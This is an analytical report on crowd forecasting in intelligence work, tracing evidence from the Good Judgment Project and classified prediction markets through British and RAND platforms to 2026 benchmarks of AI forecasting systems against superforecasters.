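In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, reported that its top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret material. People have repeated this claim about superforecasters ever since. The intelligence community never denied it, but much of the evidence on how its analysts performed is classified.

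Writers often support the claim with a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. Ignatius cannot have taken his number from that paper, because it covers forecasts made between August 2013 and May 2014, and he wrote in about the third month of that period. It is still the best public evidence. It compared the Good Judgment Project with a classified prediction market for US intelligence analysts on 139 questions. The market's average Brier score was 0.23, and the project's best formula scored 0.15, about 35 percent lower.

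That formula drew on a pool of thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters, as Tim Oliver pointed out in a comment on a review of the evidence, Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. The review originally credited superforecasters with the win, but Leech and Yagudin changed the wording to credit the project's best aggregation method. The following year, a market of superforecasters did about as well as the same formula. Superforecasters might therefore have beaten the analysts too, but that inference combines results from two different years.

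Differences in how the two sides combined their forecasts seem to explain much of the gap. The project also ran a prediction market with volunteers who used unclassified information, and it was only slightly more accurate than the classified market. The agencies might have closed most of the gap if they had asked their analysts for probabilities directly and applied the project's formula, but no published comparison has tested this.

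It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. They chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have forecast the price of the rouble. Forecasts that were more accurate than the market were also not necessarily more accurate than finished intelligence. One study found the market more accurate than the agencies' reports, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, considers that conclusion premature.

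The evidence supports the claim that volunteers with only public information, whose forecasts were combined using a good formula, beat a prediction market of analysts with access to secrets. It does not show that a typical superforecaster is 30 percent better than a typical analyst, or that secret intelligence is worthless. The same analysts might have done worse without it, and secrets may have been of little use on many questions, such as those about elections or oil prices. Warren Hatch, a superforecaster who went on to work at the company that grew out of the project, told Popular Science that its forecasts add little when a decision depends on classified information.

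### Questions a tournament can score

In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the longest for 418. The results therefore provide very little evidence about forecasts of where China's armed forces will be in ten years, a normal subject for a National Intelligence Estimate. The scores also do not show whether forecasters can predict rare shocks. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The teams had followed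 the better method, but a comparison based on that question alone would have favored the untrained people.

A question also has to be precise enough for everyone to agree on the answer. Steven Rieber, who managed ACE, gave Popular Science the example of an ODNI assessment that expected "friction" to grow as China increased its military activity around Taiwan. Policymakers care about friction, but a forecast of it can't be scored. Forecasters can replace it with several smaller questions, such as whether Chinese aircraft will cross a certain line more than a set number of times by June. Deciding whether the answers amount to growing friction still takes ordinary analysis.

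Analysts can put a probability on a present fact, such as whether a country has a nuclear weapons programme now, and officials did so about bin Laden's compound. But they can score the estimate only if the truth comes out, and for many of the secrets that agencies worry about, it never does. Popular Science slightly overstates this limit when it says that forecasting also cannot deal with the present.

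The combined forecasts also had no combined argument to support them. Team members explained their reasoning to one another, but the formula used only their numbers. In the example of the three forecasters, none of them believed the chance was 85 percent. If a minister asked for the reasons behind that figure, one forecaster could explain an estimate of 60 percent and another an estimate of 80, but the formula had reached 85 by doubling a logarithm.

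Scoring also discouraged some analysts. The government case study found that they were often reluctant to give numbers that others could check, and that anonymity made it easier for them to do so. But a reader who doubts an anonymous forecast does not know whom to ask about it, which was also a problem with the CIA's unnamed Bayesian charts.

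## Crowd forecasting platforms that agencies built and did not use, 2010–2026

ACE drew its forecasters from the public. In 2010, the year ACE began, IARPA and ODNI also opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) to intelligence personnel on their classified network. The Good Judgment Project later beat the market's forecasts. Participants traded in points, because betting money on their own subjects could have created conflicts of interest. A contract might pay 100 points if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. An analyst who put the chance at 75 percent could expect to gain 15 points by buying it at 60, and such purchases pushed the price up.

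*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it.

The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Funding ended in 2020. ACE's prediction polls, in which people stated probabilities directly, were easier to use than the market but had even less effect. The project's training module circulated among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include the polls' results in a finished report.

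### Comparing the market with intelligence reports

The agencies would have had good reason to ignore the market if their own reports had been more accurate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested this with 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Experts from several agencies had agreed on each report and expressed its probabilities in words.

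The researchers turned each forecast into a question for the market. In their invented example, a report warns that a country is at greater risk of widespread violence, and the question is whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before a certain date. They left 28 questions closer to the reports' vaguer wording. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probability each one implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one analyst assessed, their estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points.

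The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. Traders had fresher news, since the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's lead was largest on questions posted within 35 days and almost disappeared on those posted after more than 50, whereas fresher news would have made the lead grow with the delay. The market also beat a second set of readings in which the five analysts took later events into account.

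Neither source was well calibrated. The table shows how many events happened in each band of probability.

| Probability given | Reports, as read | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 of 19 | 1 of 33 |
| 20–40% | 1 of 29 | 4 of 35 |
| 40–60% | 2 of 22 | 3 of 10 |
| 60–80% | 8 of 24 | 4 of 15 |
| 80–100% | 3 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened. With each band scored at its midpoint, the market's Brier score is about 0.14 and the reports' is about 0.22. A forecaster who gave every event 18 percent would have scored about 0.15, although nobody knew that rate beforehand. The market discriminated well between events that happened and events that didn't, since all six it put above 80 percent happened and only one of the 33 it put below 20 percent did. But its probabilities for the events in between were far too high, so its overall score was only slightly better than the base rate's.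 Stastny and Lehner suspected that the questions were unusually hard.

### Mandel's objection and the reply

In 2019 Mandel, who works for Canada's defence research agency, argued that the study had not really measured the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast before reading the report and estimating what it implied. He doubted that readers could ignore a number they had just written down, and he found a correlation of 0.52 between their personal forecasts and their estimates of what the reports implied.

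He also found that the readers' personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.188 for the market. (He counted each reader's answer separately, so his score for the market differs from the rough figure above.) The readers' score improved to 0.150 after they read the reports. They had worked alone, so matching the market apparently did not require a crowd.

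Lehner and Stastny replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (2019) that two forecasts of the same events will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month and then copies out the forecasts from a weather site. Both lists will show a warmer July than January, even though the guesses did not bias the copying. A better test is whether a reader's interpretation of a report matches her own opinion more closely than it matches other readers' opinions. The average correlation was 0.43 with the reader's own opinion and 0.26 with other readers' opinions. The difference between their squares, 0.185 − 0.068, suggests that readers' own opinions explained about 12 percent of the variation in their interpretations.

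They also argued that a report has no correct probability beyond what its readers take from it. Analysts who wrote "fair chance" in a report may have had no number in mind, and if they had one, they chose not to publish it.

The reply answers the point about correlation well, but it does not explain why five readers working alone did as well as the market. That result depends partly on the measure. The readers' average absolute error was 0.371, between those of the market and the reports, though the Brier score is the better measure because absolute error rewards exaggeration. The study still shows that an official would have got a more accurate probability from the market than from reading the report. It cannot show whether the analysts who wrote the reports would have lost to the market if they had given numbers. Mandel proposed a direct test, in which analysts working in their usual way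 would answer the same questions as the market, some in words and others in numbers.

The reports had some value apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved her estimate in the opposite direction from the report's conclusion, and in 32 of those her estimate became more accurate. These readers had apparently found evidence in the analysis against the report's forecast.

### Twenty-five interviews about why analysts ignored the forecasts

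Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. All of them knew of the market and ACE. They ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor and had a median of 12 years in government. The researchers took five possible explanations for the platforms' failure from earlier scholarship and compared them with each person's answer to one main question, about how to get new crowd-forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent.

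The three researchers coded the answers permissively, counting an answer towards an explanation if any of them saw a connection, and discussed discrepancies until they agreed. An answer could support several explanations, and the average was 1.8 explanations per answer.

| Explanation | What it means | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts have no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them | 60% |
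| Lack of interest | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful | 56% |
| Perceived efficacy | Analysts and officials do not know how accurate the forecasts are | 48% |
| Ease of use | The platforms take too much time or effort | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | People distrust a number when they cannot follow the reasoning | 8% |

The gap between the top three and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three could be, since the difference between 60 and 48 percent of 25 people is three interviews.

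The bureaucratic answers were mostly about who was responsible for adoption. Two interviewees pointed out that no agency has the job of putting new analytic methods to work across the intelligence community. One of them called crowdsourcing disruptive because it gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Some interviewees also thought managers feared having their errors recorded. On efficacy, one analyst admitted that he had not known the platform was valuable "at all" and had assumed its users were bored people without real jobs.

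One interviewee who doubted that officials needed the forecasts said that most high-stakes decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. The difference would matter, for example, if evacuating an embassy were a third as bad as leaving the staff in a city that then fell. Evacuation would be worthwhile if the chance of the city falling were above 33 percent, so the two forecasts would lead to opposite decisions. But she is right about decisions where both numbers fall on the same side of the threshold, and a more accurate forecast would then be of little use.

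Most of those who cited lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could solve the problem. Analysts would have a reason to use the crowd's forecasts if a senior official asked to see them or if some appeared in the President's Daily Brief. This is plausible, but DIA's percentages had such supporters in the 1970s and did not last long after those supporters left.

### Limits of the interviews, and a proposed mandate

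The study records opinions about causes from people who were not typical. The researchers found many of them through forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, so the study left out analysts who had never heard of the market. Testing five explanations chosen beforehand could also have hidden others, but the researchers looked for these separately and found none as common as the top three.

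The figure of 8 percent probably understates how much people want reasons along with a probability, because people asked about making programmes permanent were likely to talk about sponsors and budgets. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method, and others asked for the evidence or the forecasters' expertise. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the market nor ACE systematically supplied. Samotin and colleagues discuss his remark under lack of interest. They acknowledge that people might also have had stronger views about transparency if they had used the forecasts more.

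The researchers also asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent said yes. Supporters thought this would make disagreements visible and make it harder for officials to pick the evidence they liked as a report moved to more senior levels. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality or to resent the platform. Their worry is reasonable, because a rule can easily increase citations without changing anyone's analysis.

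There was less agreement about secrecy. Of the 18 people who gave a view, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, three only a classified one, and six both. ODNI got the most votes to run it, with ten, followed by the National Intelligence Council with eight, although the council had already given up the first market. A report by Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also recommended putting a new platform somewhere central such as ODNI, and preferred combining people's stated probabilities to running another market.

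ODNI had not resumed work on crowd forecasting by December 2024, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the incoming administration to make it do so. The memo suggested that MITRE or the RAND Forecasting Initiative could host a pilot, but the RAND initiative has since closed.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the American market lost its funding. PHIA, the office that maintains the British probability scale, runs it. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). The forecasters included diplomats, police officers and spies, and the questions ranged from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to the extent of Arctic sea ice.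 About 200 people took part regularly each month, and 30 to 40 questions were open at a time.

Forecasters on Cosmic Bazaar may use only public information. *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an Arc Digital article by a former intelligence officer, describes how they work anonymously, vote for one another's comments and can attend seminars on the questions. The site ranks forecasters by accuracy, but the government does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the forecasts are.

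Little public information is available about Cosmic Bazaar's recent activity. It shared a set of questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet with INFER, an American platform, and these closed on 1 January 2024, according to RAND's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*. It is unclear whether Cosmic Bazaar is still running in late 2026.

### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

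That American platform began as Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its successor, INFER, started in 2022 under a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research and the software company Cultivate Labs. RAND, the think tank which later took over INFER, says the foundation Open Philanthropy provided seed money and that the plan was to begin with a public site and add classified ones for government.

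RAND relaunched the platform in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative, aiming to become the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on US policy questions (RAND, 2024). It still gave this as its aim in May 2025 (RAND, 2025). The initiative has since closed. RAND's closing notice gives neither a date nor a reason, but a magazine article reposted in September 2025, *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), still quoted one of the initiative's directors, so the closure probably came after that.

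The platform's archive holds 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people on 409 questions, 298 of which were scored. That is slightly more forecasts than the classified market collected, from fewer people. Forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts. RAND says the crowd's estimates informed its own research and policy analysis, but that doesn't show that the forecasts reached finished intelligence or changed an official's decision.

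### Fitting forecasts into existing methods

In May 2026 RAND published a paper in which Stebbins and colleagues propose using forecasting within the methods analysts already have, which agencies call structured analytic techniques. These include scenario planning, in which analysts work out several ways a situation could develop, and red-team analysis, in which some analysts argue from an adversary's point of view. The paper presents forecasting as a supporting discipline that would add clearer questions and better estimates of uncertainty without replacing established practice.

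*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a procedure that RAND developed with the forecasting site Metaculus. Analysts start with a few scenarios and break each into the forces that would drive it and the signals that would show it was happening. They turn the signals into questions with clear answers and keep the most informative ones. As forecasts on these questions change, the analysts revise the scenarios and brief policymakers on them.

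One scenario might be a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. A driver would be China's readiness to stop commercial shipping, a signal would be inspections of cargo ships, and the question would be whether China's coast guard will board at least five ships near the island by June. A minister may have no use for a 15 percent probability on its own, but a rise to 40 percent could show that the blockade scenario deserves more attention.

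This approach is a sensible answer to the complaint that crowd forecasts were accurate but not useful. It also lets analysts use a forecast without defending it as the conclusion of a report. But it needs many questions. Four scenarios with ten signals each would need 40, about as many as Cosmic Bazaar had open at once for the whole British government.

### What a cheap AI forecaster would change

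According to *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future*, a human forecast of this quality can take days and cost tens of thousands of dollars for a single question, and an organisation like RAND would need months to build and update forecasts on all the issues it follows. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a superforecaster team costs only thousands of dollars but takes several weeks, and argues that AI forecasters have removed this obstacle. Accuracy is no longer a good reason to prefer the slower human forecasts on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin far too small to distinguish from chance.

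With an AI forecaster, an agency would not have to persuade hundreds of busy people to log in, and an analyst could get a probability for her own question on the day she was writing about it.

Forecasting software would also make questions easier to supply. Interviewees had wanted the platforms to take questions from the National Security Council's requests, or to let analysts write some of them. A crowd can answer only a limited number, but software could work through all 40 signals in the scenario exercise every morning. Someone would still have to write questions precise enough to score. Officials often need to know what will happen if they act, such as how sending a second aircraft carrier would change the chance of a blockade. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test.

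Missing rationales would also be less of a problem with language models. The RAND platform had plenty of rationales, but a reader who wanted to know why the crowd had settled on 30 percent might face hundreds of separate comments. A language model can give a single explanation with its forecast, though an official would still need grounds to believe that the stated reasons had produced it.

These are useful improvements, but only two of the 25 interviewees had mentioned ease of use and only two transparency. The more common obstacles would remain. An office would still need to pay for an AI forecaster on a classified network, maintain it and decide where its forecasts appear, and nobody wanted to keep that role for the prediction market. An official who does not care whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent would not find the number more useful if it came from a machine. A public record of accuracy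 might persuade some sceptics, but the prediction market also had a record, and at least one analyst who could have used the market never learned that its forecasts were good.

Cheap AI forecasts would also change the argument about a mandate. The market covered only a few of the subjects analysts wrote about, so a rule requiring them to address its forecasts would seldom have applied. An AI forecaster could give a probability for every judgment in every report. Overseers could then see much more often where analysts disagreed with it, but analysts would have many more disagreements to explain and would be more tempted to explain them with a stock sentence.

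## Language models as forecasters, 2022–2026

Early AI forecasters were cheap but too inaccurate to be of much use to intelligence agencies. In July 2024 superforecasters answered a set of questions for ForecastBench, the leading public benchmark, and their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.111 (lower is better). The best AI system on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 0.133 on those questions, closer to the general public's 0.145 (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). By the summer of 2026 several systems had roughly caught up with the superforecasters. The underlying language models had improved, and developers had built programs that take a model through a long research process step by step, which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls scaffolds.

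### From a question to a probability

The simplest AI forecaster is a model given a single prompt. Metaculus, the forecasting site, gives the same prompt to dozens of models to compare them. Software first collects recent news about the question. Following the prompt, the model then writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, and the model finishes by giving a probability. At least one of these simple bots finished in the top ten of each tournament before spring 2026, when other developers' bots took all ten places.

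The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, built by the company Cassi AI, which led the benchmark that July. It first splits the question into sub-questions. For a question about whether a ceasefire will collapse within a month, these might be whether violations are increasing, when talks resume and how long similar ceasefires have lasted. The system then writes search queries, retrieves up-to-date material and discards anything irrelevant or old. Several models forecast from what remains, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. The institute gives no figures for each step, but in a test of a different system, sub-questions lowered the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, according to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI.

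Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater measured most of the other steps in their own system, using 498 ForecastBench questions. The system runs ten copies of a model, and each copy researches the question independently, using what it has found so far to decide what to look up next.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| Search, one forecast | 0.118 |
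| Search, average of ten forecasts | 0.114 |
| Search, ten forecasts and a supervisor | 0.113 |
| Full system, with recalibration | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters' median, for comparison | 0.111 |

A single run is unreliable because the model may miss an important article or start from a poor base rate. Averaging several runs removes part of this error. If one run gives an event 20 percent and another gives it 60, their Brier scores average 0.40 if the event happens and 0.20 if it does not. The averaged forecast of 40 percent scores 0.36 or 0.16, which is 0.04 better either way.

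The supervisor is another model that looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts, such as two different base rates, and runs more searches to settle them. Its forecast replaces the average of the ten only when it reports high confidence. This restriction matters because when the researchers simply asked a model to read the ten forecasts and give its own, it put too much weight on outliers and scored 0.117, worse than the plain average.

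Recalibration corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50 percent, which the researchers suspect comes from training on human feedback. They used Platt scaling, which in this form is the same formula the Good Judgment Project used for extremizing, with a factor of √3, or about 1.73. It turns 60 percent into 67 and 90 percent into 98. This step produced the largest improvement after search. The paper appears to report the same final score for a plain average with this correction, which would mean that the supervisor did not improve the score. Like extremizing, Platt scaling can be harmful when base rates are low, because it lowers a well-founded 30 percent warning of a rare event to 19 percent.

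Other developers have settled on similar methods. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that 86 percent of the winning bots in its autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of earlier bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

### Training a model on past news

Developers can also change the model itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and software adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Forecasting suits this method because a model's training data stop at some date. The model has no record of events between that date and the present, but their outcomes are already known, so software can score its forecasts at once.

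Forecasting sites could not supply enough questions, so the researchers made their own from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Another model discarded unclear questions and removed hints about the answer. More than 40 percent of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, and a model trained on uncorrected questions became a worse forecaster. About 52,000 questions remained after filtering.

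For each question the model gave an answer and a probability *q* that the answer was right. A reward derived from the Brier score pays 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This encourages honest probabilities but gives the model little reason to attempt hard questions. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, stated as 10 percent, earns on average

0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01

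The model answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time when trained on this reward alone. The researchers then added a full point for every right answer, which raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. The extra point does not depend on *q*, so the model still gains nothing by misstating its confidence.

The trained model has only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), but it had a better Brier-type score on 302 new questions than an open OpenAI model with 120 billion. It trailed a few larger models on questions from Metaculus. An agency could make training questions from its own archive in the same way, but only about events whose outcomes became known.

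### ForecastBench in July 2026

ForecastBench publishes 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and counts of violent events, and half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The systems forecast before the outcomes are known. The superforecasters have not taken part since 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for the difficulty of the questions each group answered.

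In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute describes parity as likely, but these results do not prove it, because a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. Cassi's system also scored higher than the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries were ahead in the preliminary results.

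The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. In November Alexander still cited the July comparison when he wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He estimated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus has a better design for comparing people with machines, because both answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the bots shared 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose ten bots for a team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place. On yes-or-no questions, it used the median of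 each team's forecasts.

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 18 percent lower than the professionals', for example about 41 percent when the professionals gave 50 percent.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
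| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

Wilson published the summer results on 1 December. The main findings give a p-value of 0.935 but no interval, so the interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. It allows a modest lead for either side but excludes anything close to the professionals' lead of 2025. The bots had not improved steadily before that. They did worse in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, then closed almost the whole gap by the next comparison.

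In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weaker ones pulled the median away from the better forecasts. An agency that buys several AI forecasters should therefore choose them by their track records before combining their forecasts.

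### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team in IARPA's tournament, rejects the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that the institute compared constantly improving software with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas the company normally has them debate in teams and revise their forecasts. The company also considers the questions unrepresentative. Two of the institute's sample market questions were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone could settle these from a sports or climate database, while the company's clients ask about emerging risks on which there is little data.

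Good Judgment sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute largely concedes the complaint about the old baseline, and its own post warns that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results answer the complaint better, since current professionals answered the same questions as the bots and finished barely ahead. In July, Good Judgment had cited those contests as evidence in favor of human forecasters, saying that the professionals led "by a large margin". Six weeks later, Metaculus published its spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

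The complaint about teams is harder to assess. Metaculus combined its professionals' forecasts with a simple formula, so its results are little guide to how well a group would do if it debated a question for weeks. Good Judgment is right that teams did better in the IARPA tournament's experiments, though a later reanalysis disputed how much of the benefit was real. In practice, an intelligence agency's alternative to a machine is usually its own analysts rather than a team of superforecasters, and neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus tested those analysts.

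The objection to the benchmark's questions is the strongest of the three. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised it themselves in a survey by the institute. Many thought AI would win early because so many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where fast access to data helps more than judgment. One respondent added that with new systems entering every two weeks, one of them would eventually beat the human score by luck.

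### How much comes from the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can earn a respectable score by repeating that price. Good Judgment cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A month later, *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. The table uses the benchmark's index, on which higher scores are better and always forecasting 50 percent earns a score of 50.

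| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models got almost all their apparent skill from the price they were shown, and they would have done better to copy it exactly. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than that price. Only the superforecasters and Cassi looked clearly better than the price, and neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 simultaneous tests. Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. This is fair for the superforecasters, but the institute chose Cassi's system because it led the leaderboard, which used much of the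 same data. The system's p-value of 0.004 therefore makes its lead over the price look more certain than it is.

Dominus's analysis also weakens Good Judgment's case. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." And a forecast close to the price is poor evidence of copying. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, so a competent forecaster who had never seen the price would often give a similar number.

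The institute's published index is also a poor measure of progress. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast, because the benchmark rescales everyone's score as new questions resolve. The rescaling does not affect comparisons between scores from the same date.

Whether a system copies market prices matters more to an agency than to most users, because there is no market on whether a particular general is disloyal. Alur and colleagues provide the best evidence on what a system can do without a price. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, their system scored 0.085 using only its own searches, compared with 0.096 for the market price alone (lower is better). On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about busier markets, the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. But a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight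 on the system, scored 0.106, so the system had evidently found information that the traders had missed or underrated.

Good Judgment cites a less favourable test by the Financial Times, in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the AI system's estimate dipped below 90 percent. The superforecasters were right, but on a single question a 90 percent forecast scores only 0.01 worse than a certain one on the Brier score.

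### Conditional and causal forecasts

AI forecasters have been weaker on conditional questions, such as what will happen if an official takes some action. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025. He adds that they seemed to partly misunderstand what such questions mean. The experts he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a benchmark.

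Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because governments act for reasons. Suppose the United States sometimes sends a second aircraft carrier towards Taiwan, and this always lowers the risk of a Chinese blockade. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical months.

| | Second carrier sent | Not sent |
|---|---|---|
| Tense months | 32 blockades in 160 (20%) | 12 in 40 (30%) |
| Calm months | 1 in 40 (2.5%) | 38 in 760 (5%) |
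| All months | 33 in 200 (16.5%) | 50 in 800 (6%) |

A forecaster might correctly put the chance of a blockade at 16.5 percent if the carrier goes and 6 percent if it stays. An official might then keep the carrier at home to make a blockade less likely, which would be a mistake because the carrier goes mainly when a blockade is already likely. Zlotnick encountered a version of this problem in the 1960s with President Kennedy's warnings about missiles in Cuba.

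The remedy is to compare like with like by asking for separate forecasts for tense and calm months. Real decisions involve many such circumstances, and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. No human team could forecast them all, but software could, and Alexander says at least one company tries something similar. Nobody has published a study of how well it works. The main difficulty is checking the forecasts, because history shows only what happened after the decision a government actually made. The institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one move and play on. This can show whether a model distinguishes causes from coincidences in the game, but China's leaders may be harder to predict than a computer opponent.

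### Sparse evidence and unfolding crises

AI forecasters depend heavily on what they can read. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction-market questions with the prices hidden. On the 64 questions that closed within days, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search was far worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent, because the questions concerned current events and the model had only old training data. An analyst with three secret reports is in a different position, because the reports are few but recent. Still, the result suggests that a system's score on well-reported subjects is a poor guide to its accuracy where little information exists.

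de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why reading matters so much. He is a forecaster who argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, and he has since changed his mind and begun working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In half an hour, he says, a system can do research that would take him a week. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to forecast the pope's travels. He thinks this thoroughness makes up for weaker judgment. If so, much of the advantage would disappear on a question with hardly anything to read. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment makes a stronger claim, that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, machines are "backward looking by definition". The recent results make that hard to accept as a general rule, since the same systems now match professionals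 on many questions about changing events.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence from a war. It covers 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran and the fighting spread. At each moment, five models received news reports from before that point and answered three to five questions, 42 in all. The models had no search tools and made no repeated forecasts, so the setup was much simpler than Cassi's system.

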